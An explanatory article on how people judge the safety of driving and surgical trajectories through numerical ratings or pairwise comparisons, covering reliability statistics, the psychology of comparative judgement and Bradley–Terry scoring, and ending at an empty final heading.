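# Asking people which trajectory is safer: comparisons and numerical ratings in driving and surgery

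## What does it mean to ask which of two trajectories is safer?

Developers of self-driving cars and teachers of surgery both rely on people to judge how well a machine or a trainee has handled a risky task. The rater usually watches short videos, and the judgement takes one of two forms. An *absolute rating* is a number or scale level that the rater gives to one item on its own. A *pairwise comparison* is a choice of which of two items has more of a stated quality, such as safety. Here, each item is a *trajectory*, the path and timing of a vehicle or surgical instrument through one stretch of a task. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, define a driving trajectory similarly, as a path on the map as a function of time. The definition includes timing because two cars can follow the same line down a street at very different speeds.

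Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the road beside a van parked at the kerb. One car passes at 40 km/h, swinging half a metre over the centre line to leave the pedestrian two metres of room. Another slows to 15 km/h, keeps to its lane and leaves one metre. Helou and colleagues scored simulated drives against 14 written rules, and both passes are open to objection under those rules. The wide pass crosses a lane boundary and puts part of the car on the wrong side of the road. The slow pass runs closer to the van and the pedestrian, though the rules require less clearance from a pedestrian at lower speeds.

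Or suppose a surgeon has to put a stitch through tissue close to a blood vessel. In one clip she drives the needle through in a single smooth arc, two millimetres from the vessel. In another she stops twice and keeps the needle five millimetres away. Researchers on surgical video often work with clips of about this length. *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos* describes how raters divided recordings of the step that joins the bladder to the urethra. They split each stitch into handling, driving and withdrawing the needle, and each part makes a clip of roughly 10 to 30 seconds.

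Nobody is hurt in any of these four clips, so "safer" has to refer to outcomes that the clips don't show. Safety depends on how often somebody would get hurt, and how badly, if the driver made the same pass a thousand times, with the pedestrian stepping backwards in some runs and a cyclist coming the other way in others. The rater sees only one of those runs and has to imagine the rest.

### What a rating contains and what a comparison contains

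Waymo, the self-driving car company, has published absolute ratings for a set of rare and difficult road situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A trained rater scores three possible five-second trajectories from 0 (worst) to 10 (perfect). Each trajectory starts at 10, and the rater takes off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for a fault in braking or efficiency. The deductions add up, and the rater may take off extra points when several faults coincide.

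Under this procedure, the two cars passing the van can get the same score. A rater who thinks the wide pass risked a collision with oncoming traffic deducts 2 points and gives it 8. The same rater may think the slow pass involved unnecessary braking and poor progress, and deduct 1 point for each, which also leaves 8 before any discretionary deduction. Someone who sees only the two scores can't tell which car had the safety problem, or that there was one.

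Suppose we ask the rater which pass was safer, and the rater answers "the slow one". This answer is *ordinal* information, which gives only the order. *Cardinal* information also gives the size of differences. If the rater had scored the passes 8 and 5, the scores would at least have the form of cardinal information, with an order, a gap of three points, and a position for each pass on a scale that also holds trajectories from other streets. Whether the gap means anything depends on how the rater uses the scale. The step from 8 to 7 may not stand for the same loss of safety as the step from 3 to 2, and if it doesn't, the scores are only ordinal information.

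A comparison avoids that problem because it conveys less. It doesn't show how much safer one trajectory is than the other, or how safe either one is, so the slow pass may be exemplary or just the less reckless of two bad passes. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a thesis on teaching robots through comparisons, counts the small amount of information in each answer as an important limitation of the method. A choice between two options carries at most one bit. Researchers can recover the size of the differences from many such choices with a statistical model, most often the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one item is chosen over another depends on the difference between their hidden scores.

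One set of surgical recordings has been judged both by numerical rating and by comparison. *A study of crowdsourced segment-level surgical skill assessment using pairwise rankings* (Malpani, Vedula and colleagues, 2015) used videos of 18 surgeons who sutured and tied knots on a bench-top model with a surgical robot. An expert had already scored each session from 1 to 5 on six criteria, for a total between 6 and 30. Each session held three repetitions of the task, and each repetition held several manoeuvres, so a trainee could not tell from the total which stitch or knot had gone badly. Malpani and colleagues therefore cut the videos into manoeuvres, typically 20 to 30 seconds long, and showed people two of the same kind side by side. The viewers picked one and marked how confident they were. Asking for confidence is an easy way to recover a little information about the size of the difference,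 which a choice alone leaves out, though a confident rater may have seen a large difference or may just be a confident person.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how closely repeated judgements agree, whether from the same rater on different days or from different raters. *Validity* is how closely judgements track what they are meant to measure, which here is actual safety. Researchers can measure reliability from the judgements alone, but to measure validity they need outside evidence about harm, and most studies have little of it.

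For choices and categories the usual measure of reliability is *kappa*, which is agreement between raters corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of videos and pick the same one in 80. That sounds good, but two people who tossed coins would agree on about 50. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that the raters could have gained over chance:

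(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

The correction depends on how the answers are spread. If two raters label trajectories "threat" or "no threat", and both answer "no threat" 80% of the time, chance alone produces 68% agreement (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 80% of the trajectories, kappa is only about 0.38. Percentage agreement alone is therefore a poor measure of reliability, and kappas from studies with different mixes of easy and dangerous scenes are hard to compare. Fleiss' kappa is a variant for more than two raters. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 for labels of added driving threats, among three of the project's own researchers.

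Numerical ratings call for the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC: the share of variation in ratings that comes from the items rather than from raters and noise. Take a set of scores whose variance splits into 4 from differences between trajectories, 2 from differences between raters and 2 left over. The rater part reflects *rater offset*, a rater's habit of scoring everything higher or lower than other raters do. If a researcher needs raters to give the same number, offset is an error like any other, and the ICC for absolute agreement is

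4 / (4 + 2 + 2) = 0.5

If it is enough that raters space the trajectories alike, offset does no damage and drops out. The ICC for consistency is

4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67

If one rater gives three trajectories 9, 7 and 4 and another gives them 7, 5 and 2, their ratings are perfectly consistent even though they never give the same trajectory the same score. If they each named the safer trajectory in every pair, their answers would be identical, because an offset moves both scores in a pair by the same amount. It also matters whether an intraclass correlation (ICC) describes one rater or an average of several. If differences between trajectories contribute 4 units of variance, and rater and leftover variance together contribute another 4, averaging four raters per trajectory reduces the second figure to 1 and raises absolute agreement from 0.5 to 0.8.

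Measured ICCs can be low even among specialists. In *Crowdsourcing assessment of surgeon dissection of renal artery*, surgical experts completed a training module and then rated videos on GEARS, a standard form for assessing robotic surgery skills, with an ICC of 0.38. The ratings of at least 30 online workers per video still correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.82, which fits the arithmetic above because averages can be steady even when single ratings vary.

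Agreement between raters does not establish that their judgments are valid. Ten raters might all choose the smooth stitch because it looks assured, and all be wrong about the vessel. A high reliability figure may also measure something other than agreement between raters. *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* reports on 149 online workers who rated simulated prostate removals with a modified GEARS form. Internal consistency, the agreement between different items on the form, was 0.94, but agreement between workers was only 0.29, and their ratings failed to separate surgeons of different skill. Agreement between two experienced surgeons was 0.61, and their ratings did separate the skill levels. Because the operations were simulated, the study could check ratings against surgeons' skill levels but not against injuries to patients.

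### Five questions that are easy to confuse

Validity also depends on which question raters are asked. Researchers have used at least five: which trajectory is safer, more dangerous, more skilful or more reasonable, and which one the rater prefers overall. Only the first explicitly mentions safety, and in several studies that look like evidence on it, researchers asked a different question.

*Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule-based ranking of car trajectories against the votes of 21 people, who watched pairs of simplified overhead animations ("BEV" stands for bird's-eye view). They were told to choose the *preferable* trajectory, not the safer one. In three of the seven pairs, neither car hit anything or drove onto a walkway. Those pairs differed in route length or in how near the car got to its destination,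 so by the ranking's own rules the votes on them could not be about safety. The paper's main result, 84.9% agreement between the votes and the ranking, includes those three pairs.

Sun and colleagues came closer by showing raters a driving program's trajectory beside an expert driver's in the same scene and asking whether the program's choice would "introduce any additional driving threat". Raters could answer yes, no or not sure. The question is about danger, but a "no" doesn't distinguish a trajectory that is just as safe as the expert's from one that is safer. The study also used "threat" broadly. The guidance told raters to answer yes if the program added an unnecessary manoeuvre, and the list of 32 threats ranges from collision risks to poor-quality driving and failure to follow the route.

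Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* that "more dangerous" does not simply mean "less safe". They define perceived danger as the anticipation of harmful consequences from an actual or imagined interaction. They argue that people notice danger but rarely think about feeling safe until they begin to feel unsafe, so lacking one feeling is not the same as having the other. Their own evidence comes from people who rated one robot at a time on a six-point scale. In a forced choice between two drives, people may well pick opposite drives when asked which is safer and which is more dangerous, but researchers should check this before assuming it.

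Surgical studies tend to ask about skill. Malpani and colleagues, for example, asked which manoeuvre the surgeon had performed with greater skill. Skill and safety overlap. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* describes raters who judged needle driving by its smoothness because a smooth push is less likely to injure the tissue. That criterion favours a smooth stitch over a halting one without accounting for how close either comes to a vessel.

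"Reasonable" is broader still. Helou and colleagues showed people two drives through the same simulated scene and asked which was more reasonable. In one pair, the car in the first drive changed lanes to keep its distance from a pedestrian who was off the road, and the car in the second passed closer. All 14 raters chose the closer pass. They may have thought that the extra distance made no difference to safety, or that it made some difference but wasn't worth a lane change. Answers to a question about reasonableness can't show which explanation is right.

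A rater's overall preference reflects everything they care about, including time. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a paper on training machines from human feedback, illustrates this with a pair of videos. In one, a car stays behind a slow driver on a single-lane road. In the other, it overtakes legally and without mishap, and gets further in the same time. A rater who prefers the second video may believe that overtaking was equally safe, or may accept some extra risk to arrive sooner. The choice also depends on how much the rater trusts the car to get back into its lane.

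Which question a study should ask depends on who will use the answers. Some developers use them to train a *reward model*, a function that scores behaviour, and a machine then tries to maximise the score. Bıyık trained such functions from comparisons of robot trajectories, some of them in simulated driving. Overall preference may be what these developers want, as long as nobody later describes the result as a measure of safety. Engineers who test a driving specification, a written account of how a car should behave, have good reason to ask about reasonableness, since the specification covers road manners as well as collisions. Helou and colleagues, for example, took the lane-change votes as a sign that their rule on distance from off-road pedestrians might be too strict.

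Surgical educators want to show trainees what to practise, so it is natural for them to ask which performance was more skilful. They also have reason to expect the answers to bear on safety, because poorer technical skill is associated with more complications, repeat operations and deaths, as Malpani and colleagues note. But that association holds across surgeons and their patients, and does not determine which of two particular stitches put the vessel at greater risk.

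## Why is it easier to compare two trajectories than to score one?

Scoring a trajectory requires more of a rater than choosing between two, whatever quality a study asks about. A rater who gives the slow pass by the van a 7 for safety has to judge how safe it was, decide what a 7 means, and keep to that meaning for the next clip. Saying that the slow pass was safer than the wide one only requires getting the direction of the difference right. Psychologists have offered several explanations for why comparing is easier, mostly based on experiments with simple stimuli such as tones and lines, and some apply to driving and surgery better than others.

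### Impressions vary from one occasion to the next

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions will sometimes reverse the choice. He concluded that a sample's impression on a person varies from one look to the next, following a bell curve around a typical value, which he called the sample's scale value.

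For the two passes by the van, let S₁ be the scale value of the slow pass and S₂ that of the wide pass, and let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the impressions they produce. On a given occasion, the rater has an impression *a* of the slow pass and *b* of the wide one. The rater calls the slow pass safer if *a* − *b* is positive, so the answer gives only the sign of the difference.

The difference between two such impressions also follows a bell curve. Its mean is S₁ − S₂ and its variance is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂, where r is the correlation between the two errors. The proportion of occasions on which the slow pass wins is the part of this curve that lies above zero. A table of the normal distribution converts that proportion into a number of standard deviations, x, which is 0 for 50%, about 0.5 for 69% and about 1 for 84%. Thurstone's law follows:

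S₁ − S₂ = x √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

In Case V, the simplest version of Thurstone's model, the errors are uncorrelated and both items have the same spread, which serves as the unit of measurement. The square root is then √2, and S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142x. A rater who picks the slow pass 84% of the time places it about 1.4 units above the wide one, and a rater who picks it 69% of the time places it about 0.7 units above. Neither rater has to give a number, because the size of the gap is calculated from how often they contradict themselves.

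To try the idea on something with no physical measure, Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, gave 266 students every pairing of 19 offences, 171 pairs in all. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair and guessed if they had to. Thurstone used the answers to place the offences on a scale, then worked back from the scale to the percentages. Seduction came out at 2.273 and forgery at 1.562, with standard errors of 0.438 and 0.613, so the gap in standard deviations was

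(2.273 − 1.562) / √(0.438² + 0.613²) = 0.94

That implies that 83% of the students should have called seduction worse, and 82% did. For some other pairs, the prediction was off by as much as 8 or 9 percentage points. Because he had fitted the scale to the same answers, the exercise tested only whether the choices were consistent with one another. Thurstone was clear that he was measuring how serious the students thought the offenses were, and their judgments might be quite wrong by an objective standard. A safety scale for trajectories built this way likewise measures how safe raters judge them to be.

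These reasons don't yet show that comparison is more accurate. Thurstone stressed that every comparison contains two errors of observation, one for each item. If the errors are independent and each impression has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the impressions has a standard deviation of 1.41, so a comparison is noisier than a single impression.

The advantage comes from r, the correlation between the errors in the two impressions. Thurstone observed that a person in a generous mood will see a little more merit than usual in both samples, and this shared error cancels out of the difference. Raising r from 0 to 0.8 reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 1.41 to 0.63. A rater who scores the slow pass on Monday and the wide pass on Thursday loses this benefit because their mood has changed in between.

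Thurstone also described the opposite effect, in which a very good sample can make its neighbour look worse. This contrast makes r negative and exaggerates the difference. He expected it to be strong for lifted weights and shades of grey but slight for complex items such as handwriting, and a driving clip is surely closer to handwriting.

Few studies ask one rater about the same pair hundreds of times. Most ask many people once each, as Thurstone did with the offences, and he called this a weak point in his argument. If 84% of raters choose the slow pass, they may all be somewhat unsure, or 16% of them may be convinced that slow driving near a parked van is dangerous. The equation gives the same gap in both cases.

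### People can identify only a few levels

A rater's mood would matter less if people could reliably tell the levels of a scale apart. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments on how many levels people can distinguish. In one of them, listeners heard a tone, identified it by number and then learned the right answer. They made no mistakes when there were two or three different tones, few when there were four, and many when there were five or more.

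Miller expressed the limit in bits. One bit is enough to tell apart two equally likely alternatives, two bits are enough for four, and three bits are enough for eight. However many tones the experimenter used, listeners' answers about pitch never carried more than about 2.5 bits, which is equivalent to identifying about six tones without error. The limit was about five levels for loudness and four for the saltiness of water. Across all the single qualities in the review, the average was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 levels.

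Spreading the tones over a range about 20 times wider hardly helped the listeners, so their difficulty wasn't that neighbouring tones sounded alike. Allowing finer answers didn't help either. In an experiment on judging where a pointer stood between two marks, some people could answer with any number from 0 to 100 and others only with the positions in use. Both groups' answers conveyed about 3.25 bits, enough to distinguish roughly ten positions. If safety behaves similarly, ratings on a 100-point scale will look finer than ratings on a 10-point scale but won't reflect finer judgements.

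Unlike a tone that varies in only one quality, a driving clip varies in many at once, and people are much better at identifying such items. When tones varied in six qualities and listeners rated each quality separately, their answers carried 7.2 bits, enough to distinguish about 150 tones. But Miller noted that accuracy on any one quality falls as others are added. A rater may recognise hundreds of drives and still place them only roughly on a single scale from dangerous to safe. Waymo's procedure therefore makes sense, because the rater takes off points for separate kinds of fault, which replaces one fine judgement with several rough ones.

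Miller listed relative judgement first among the ways to get around the limit, but he didn't review the evidence for it or claim that a comparison conveys more information. A choice between two trajectories conveys one bit, less than half of what his listeners conveyed when identifying one tone, and raters find the choice easier partly because they have to provide less information.

### A rating may already be a comparison

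The low limit is puzzling because people can tell two neighbouring items apart almost perfectly when those are the only two in the set, but start to confuse them when more items are added. Stewart, Brown and Chater proposed in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005) that this happens because people have no dependable long-term memory of absolute levels, so they judge each item against the one before it.

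Their evidence comes largely from sequence effects, in which earlier items influence later answers. People's answers are biased towards the item they have just judged (*assimilation*) and away from items further back (*contrast*). Stewart and colleagues knew of no experiment on identifying levels that had failed to find strong effects of this kind.

In their relative judgement model, a listener starts from the correct answer to the previous tone, which the experimenter has just supplied, and adds the perceived step up or down to the new one. Part of the previous step is still in mind and contaminates the new step. Leaving out random noise and a scaling constant, the answer is

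previous correct answer + current step + α × previous step

plus smaller shares of steps further back. The weight α came out between about 0.07 and 0.31 in the data sets to which they fitted the model.

For example, a listener might hear tones 2, 7 and 5 from a set of ten, with α = 0.2. The step from 7 to 5 is −2, but a fifth of the earlier +5 step from 2 to 7 carries over, so the listener perceives a step of −2 + 1 = −1 and answers 7 − 1 = 6 instead of 5. The error is towards the recent 7 (assimilation) and away from the earlier 2 (contrast), so one mechanism produces both effects.

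The model explains the limit on how many levels people can identify by adding noise when the listener turns the perceived step into a number. This noise matters more when more answers remain possible. Listeners have much less trouble with direction. In one of the researchers' own experiments, people mistook a rise for a fall, or the reverse, in only 1.2% of responses.

An earlier experiment by Stewart and Chater, which Stewart and colleagues cite, supports the idea. People identified sounds at eight loudness levels, each played at random as a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed, the previous sound had less influence on the answer. Accuracy also fell, as we would expect if listeners had been relying on a comparison between the two sounds that was now harder to make. If the previous sound had only biased an absolute judgement, accuracy should have improved.

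Other psychologists dispute the model. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, accepted that it predicts most of the classic patterns in people's choices but objected that it doesn't predict how long the choices take. They also found that people become more accurate after a large jump between items. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict this improvement, but conceded that it underestimates the size. Stewart and colleagues had already accepted that people's judgements of loudness can drift towards the scale they used the day before, so some memory of absolute levels must survive. Chandrasekaran (2019) still described theorists as spread between two strongly divergent positions.

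The model does not transfer directly to safety ratings, because nobody tells a safety rater the correct score after each clip. But a rater's score for the slow pass may still depend partly on whether the previous clip showed a near miss or a quiet drive, which would make the rating partly a comparison with the previous clip. Simple labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" may not avoid the problem either. *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, by Stewart, Brown and Chater, found strong sequence effects when people only had to sort items into categories. With a pairwise comparison, the researcher can at least choose the other item and record what it was.

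### Raters use the same scale differently

Further errors arise when several raters share the work. Suppose rater 1 would give trajectories X and Y scores of 8 and 6, and rater 2 would give them 5 and 3. Both raters think X is safer by 2 points, but rater 2 scores everything 3 points lower.

| | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rater 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Rater 2 | 5 | 3 |

Suppose that, to save time, each trajectory goes to only one rater. Rater 1 gives Y a 6, and Rater 2 gives X a 5. Y gets the higher score, though both raters would have put X first. This happens whenever the harsher rater gets the better trajectory and the offset between the raters is larger than the gap between the trajectories.

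If either rater had seen both trajectories, they would have chosen X as the safer one, because a rater's offset applies to both trajectories and cancels out, as a generous mood does in Thurstone's account. Other differences in how people use the scale don't affect the choice either. A rater who never goes above 7, or who gives most trajectories a score between 4 and 6, will still choose X if it seems safer.

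Ratings can also avoid this error. If both raters score both trajectories, X averages 6.5 and Y 4.5, which is the right order. If each rater scores a large random selection of clips, a researcher can estimate the raters' offsets and subtract them. The example is therefore more an argument against assigning single ratings carelessly than against ratings in general, and only direct tests can establish which format is more reliable in practice. Neither format removes a real disagreement. If rater 1 cares most about the distance to the pedestrian and rater 2 about the car's position over the centre line, they may choose different passes, and adjusting their scales won't make them agree.

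### Safety is harder to score than loudness

Miller's listeners were identifying tones, which have a measurable frequency, and the experimenter could tell them at once whether they were right. Safety raters don't get that feedback, and safety has no everyday unit. People can picture 40 km/h or two metres, but few have any sense of what a one-in-ten-thousand chance of injury looks like on video.

Engineers do have substitutes with units, such as time-to-collision, the number of seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* that such measures depend on simplified assumptions about motion and can become unreliable when people speed up, steer or react. For example, the pedestrian beside the van is standing still and neither car is heading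 for her, so neither pass has a time-to-collision, despite the danger that she might step back.

Li and colleagues frame the rater's task as estimating the probability that the present situation will lead to a collision, which no recording contains. Crashes are also rare, and a well-known study that recorded ordinary drivers in 100 cars captured few of them in millions of miles. Even a recording of a crash doesn't show how dangerous each moment was, because the label "crash" applies equally to the impact and to the seconds before it, when the driver might still have had time to stop.

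Most unsafe trajectories end well, so a rater whose scores are too generous seldom finds out from outcomes. Suppose the wide pass injures somebody once in 10,000 runs and the slow pass once in 100,000, which makes the wide pass ten times as dangerous. A person who watched 1,000 wide passes would still have about a 90% chance of seeing no injury, and would probably think the manoeuvre was fine. The same problem arises in surgery when a needle passes two millimetres from a vessel without hitting it.

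A rater can compare two trajectories without estimating how likely either is to cause harm. If two cars pass the same pedestrian at the same distance and one is going twice as fast, the rater can call the faster one more dangerous. Features that both clips share, such as the van, the narrow street and the chance that the pedestrian steps back, matter much less to this answer than they would to a score.

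Li and colleagues argue that judging which of two traffic situations is more critical is "often more tractable" than assigning a collision probability to each. They offer this as a premise and do not test it on human raters. Their pairs of situations come from driving records, simulation and physical reasoning; for example, they treat a moment close to a crash as more dangerous than an earlier one. The premise is most plausible when one trajectory is worse in every respect. Our two passes involve a trade-off, because the wide one risks meeting oncoming traffic and the slow one runs closer to the pedestrian. A rater who compares them has to weigh two unlikely accidents against each other, which may be nearly as hard as scoring each pass.

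### Seeing both options can change the judgement

The psychologist Christopher Hsee's work suggests that people may find comparing easier than scoring because they are making a different judgement. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), he asked students what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among students who saw only one, offers tended to be higher for the smaller, undamaged one.

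Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anybody can see that a torn cover is a defect. The cover therefore dominates their judgment of a single dictionary, but the number of entries has more influence when they see two dictionaries and can compare the numbers.

He then predicted a reversal in advance. Students acted as employers hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5; the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average salaries that the students offered:

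| | 70 programs, grade 3.0 | 10 programs, grade 4.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students who saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Seeing the candidates together was enough to cause the reversal. People answered the same question in every condition, so the switch from ratings to choices can't explain it.

Something similar could easily happen with trajectories. A rater who sees only the wide pass will notice that the car crosses the centre line, because drivers know they aren't supposed to do that, but may have little idea whether two metres is a generous distance from a pedestrian. When the rater also sees the slow pass, which leaves only one metre, the difference in distance becomes obvious. In the surgical clips, the surgeon's two pauses are easy to notice on their own, but the needle's distance from the vessel may mean little until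 the rater sees another clip with a different distance. Showing clips side by side can therefore change the ranking even if people watch just as carefully.

Comparing two options may change people's judgement for the better. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw one set of dinnerware at a time valued 24 intact pieces above a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. When people saw the sets side by side, they valued the larger one more. The separate judgement looks like a mistake, since the larger set contains everything in the smaller one. If distance from a vessel matters more to safety than a smooth rhythm, a format that draws attention to distance suits a safety study.

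In one of Hsee's 1996 experiments, students priced two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. Lower distortion is better, but few students knew what counted as low. Students who saw both players offered more for the 5-disc player, while those who saw only one offered more for the 20-disc player. Hsee then told another group that ratings on the market ran from 0.002% to 0.012%. The reversal disappeared, and students who saw only one player also offered more for the one with less distortion. This result supports comparison, because better-informed students ranked the players the same way separately as they did side by side. It also suggests that ratings could be improved by showing raters the range of distances and speeds before they start.

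The objection still has some force when the most noticeable difference is trivial. Two drives that leave gaps of 2.0 and 2.2 metres may be equally safe for practical purposes, but a rater who has to choose one will look for a difference and can see the 20 centimetres. We can't tell from Hsee's experiments how often this happens, because he measured what students would pay for goods and employees, and there may be no right price apart from what the buyer wants. Safety does have a right answer, because the wide pass would injure people at some rate whether or not anyone had also watched the slow pass. Researchers could therefore in principle check both kinds of judgement against injuries, or against many simulated runs of the same scene.

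## How do many comparisons become one safety score?

After raters have compared many trajectories, a researcher has their choices but no scores to check against injuries or simulated runs. Thurstone's law turns the choices about one pair into a gap between two items. With dozens of trajectories, the researcher needs a single set of scores that fits all the choices and also covers pairs that nobody compared. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised in the late 1920s to rate chess players. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traces his interest to sensory tests such as tasting, which have no natural measuring scale.

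### From choices to gaps

Let *a* and *b* be the hidden safety scores of drives A and B. The model gives the chance that a rater calls A safer as

P(A over B) = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Rearranging the formula shows that the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds:

a − b = ln [P(A over B) / P(B over A)]

Suppose 15 of 20 raters call A safer than B, and 16 of 20 call B safer than C. The odds for A over B are 15 to 5, so the gap between their scores is ln 3 = 1.10. The odds for B over C are 16 to 4, so the gap between their scores is ln 4 = 1.39. Nobody has compared A with C, but adding the two gaps gives ln 12 = 2.48. Odds of 12 to 1 mean a 92% chance, so the model predicts that about 18.5 of 20 raters will call A safer than C.

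The prediction assumes that odds multiply along a chain, here 3 × 4 = 12. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that this assumption alone is enough to derive the model. Raters' actual choices may not follow it.

To fit many pairs together, researchers use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the raters' actual answers most probable. If the answers are independent, their probability is proportional to

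L = P(A over B)^15 × P(B over A)^5 × P(B over C)^16 × P(C over B)^4

If A and B had equal scores, the product of the first two factors would be about one in a million. A gap of 1.10 makes this product as large as possible, about 14 times its value at equal scores.

Two gaps can match two results exactly. Now suppose another 20 raters compare A with C, and 17 choose A instead of the predicted 18.5. No set of scores can match all three results. The best compromise shrinks the gaps to 0.91 and 1.16:

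| Pair | Raters who chose the first drive | Model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 15 of 20 | 14.2 |
| B and C | 16 of 20 | 15.2 |
| A and C | 17 of 20 | 17.8 |

In a Bradley–Terry fit, each drive's predicted number of wins always equals its actual number, which here is 32 for A, 21 for B and 7 for C. The scores depend only on these totals and on how often each pair was compared.

Bradley works through a real taste test with 372 comparisons of four versions of a product. Nobody compared the third version with the fourth, but the fitted scores imply that the third would win about 62% of the time. The model predicted that the first version would beat the second about 24 times in 140, and it won 28. A test of the overall fit gave no reason to doubt the model.

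The scores are imprecise, even though they are given to two decimals. For a single pair, the standard error of the gap between scores is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of answers and p is the share who chose the first item. If 15 of 20 people chose the first item, the standard error is 0.52, so the 95% interval around the gap of 1.10 runs from about 0.1 to 2.1. Uncertainty also grows when a gap is inferred through a chain of comparisons. With only the first two results, the prediction that 18.5 of 20 people would choose A over C has an interval from about 15 to nearly all 20.

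Thurstone's model differs only in the shape it assumes for errors in people's impressions. Thurstone used the bell curve, while one way to derive the Bradley–Terry model uses the Gumbel curve, which has a longer tail on one side. Hamilton and colleagues describe a psychological argument that an impression follows the bell curve if it averages many small stimuli, and typically follows the Gumbel curve if the strongest stimulus determines it. By this reasoning, Thurstone's model suits a rater who judges a drive by its general feel, and Bradley–Terry suits one who judges it by its most alarming moment. In practice the choice hardly matters. In the first example, Thurstone's Case V predicts 18.7 of 20 judgments for A over C, and Bradley–Terry predicts 18.5.

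### The scores have no zero point

The formula uses only the differences between scores. If C scores 0, B scores 1.39 and A scores 2.48, adding 5 to each gives 5, 6.39 and 7.48 but changes none of the differences, so the predictions stay the same. The choices are therefore equally consistent with three very safe drives and three reckless ones.

Software therefore needs an arbitrary rule to produce definite numbers. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) sets the first item's score to 0. Bradley makes the exponentials of the scores add up to 1. Because these rules are arbitrary, a drive with a score of 0 or below is not necessarily unsafe. Adding raters doesn't make zero meaningful, because every new comparison also concerns a difference. A meaningful zero has to come from outside the comparisons, for example from an event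 whose danger is already known.

A large gap between two scores means that raters tend to agree on which trajectory is safer, but it doesn't show how much safer. With odds of 3 to 1 for A over B, a rater is three times as likely to pick A as B, but B doesn't necessarily injure three times as many people. If B were ten times as dangerous but the difference was hard to see on video, raters would split almost evenly and the gap would be close to zero. They might all choose A if the difference in danger was tiny but obvious.

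### Which comparisons the fit needs

To put all the items on one scale, the comparisons have to connect them all. Suppose raters compare ten clips of a narrow street with one another and ten motorway clips with one another, but never compare a street clip with a motorway clip. Each group then has its own arbitrary zero, so a researcher could add 5 to every motorway score without changing how well the scores fit the comparisons. Butler and Whelan (2000) call the predicted result of a comparison between such groups "arbitrary" in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*.

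Comparing one street clip once with one motorway clip would connect the groups, but the scores would still have no best fit. If the street clip wins, the likelihood keeps rising as the researcher moves the street scores further above the motorway scores. The mathematician Lester Ford gave the exact condition for a best fit in 1957. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other at least once. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states this condition using a diagram with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. It must be possible to get from any item to any other by following the arrows.

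A single drive that every rater calls safer is enough to violate Ford's condition. If all 20 raters choose A over B, the probability of that result is 38% when the gap between their scores is 3, 87% when it is 5, and 99.9% when it is 10. The probability keeps rising as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Thurstone's model fails in the same way.

*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) describes one remedy, which is to add a small amount to every count before fitting. Adding 0.5 turns 20–0 into 20.5–0.5 and gives a gap of ln 41 = 3.71. Adding 0.1 gives 5.30, so the gap depends heavily on the constant the researcher chooses. This is a problem for safety studies because the most dangerous drives are the most likely to lose every comparison. The answers show that such a drive is the worst in the set but give little information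 about how much worse it is.

For this reason, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise comparing items similar enough for raters to disagree. The information one answer gives about the gap between two items is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.0475 for a pair that splits 95 to 5, so an answer about the even pair gives about five times as much information. Items that are far apart can still share a scale if a chain of closer pairs links them, though the errors along the chain add up.

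### When choices run in a circle

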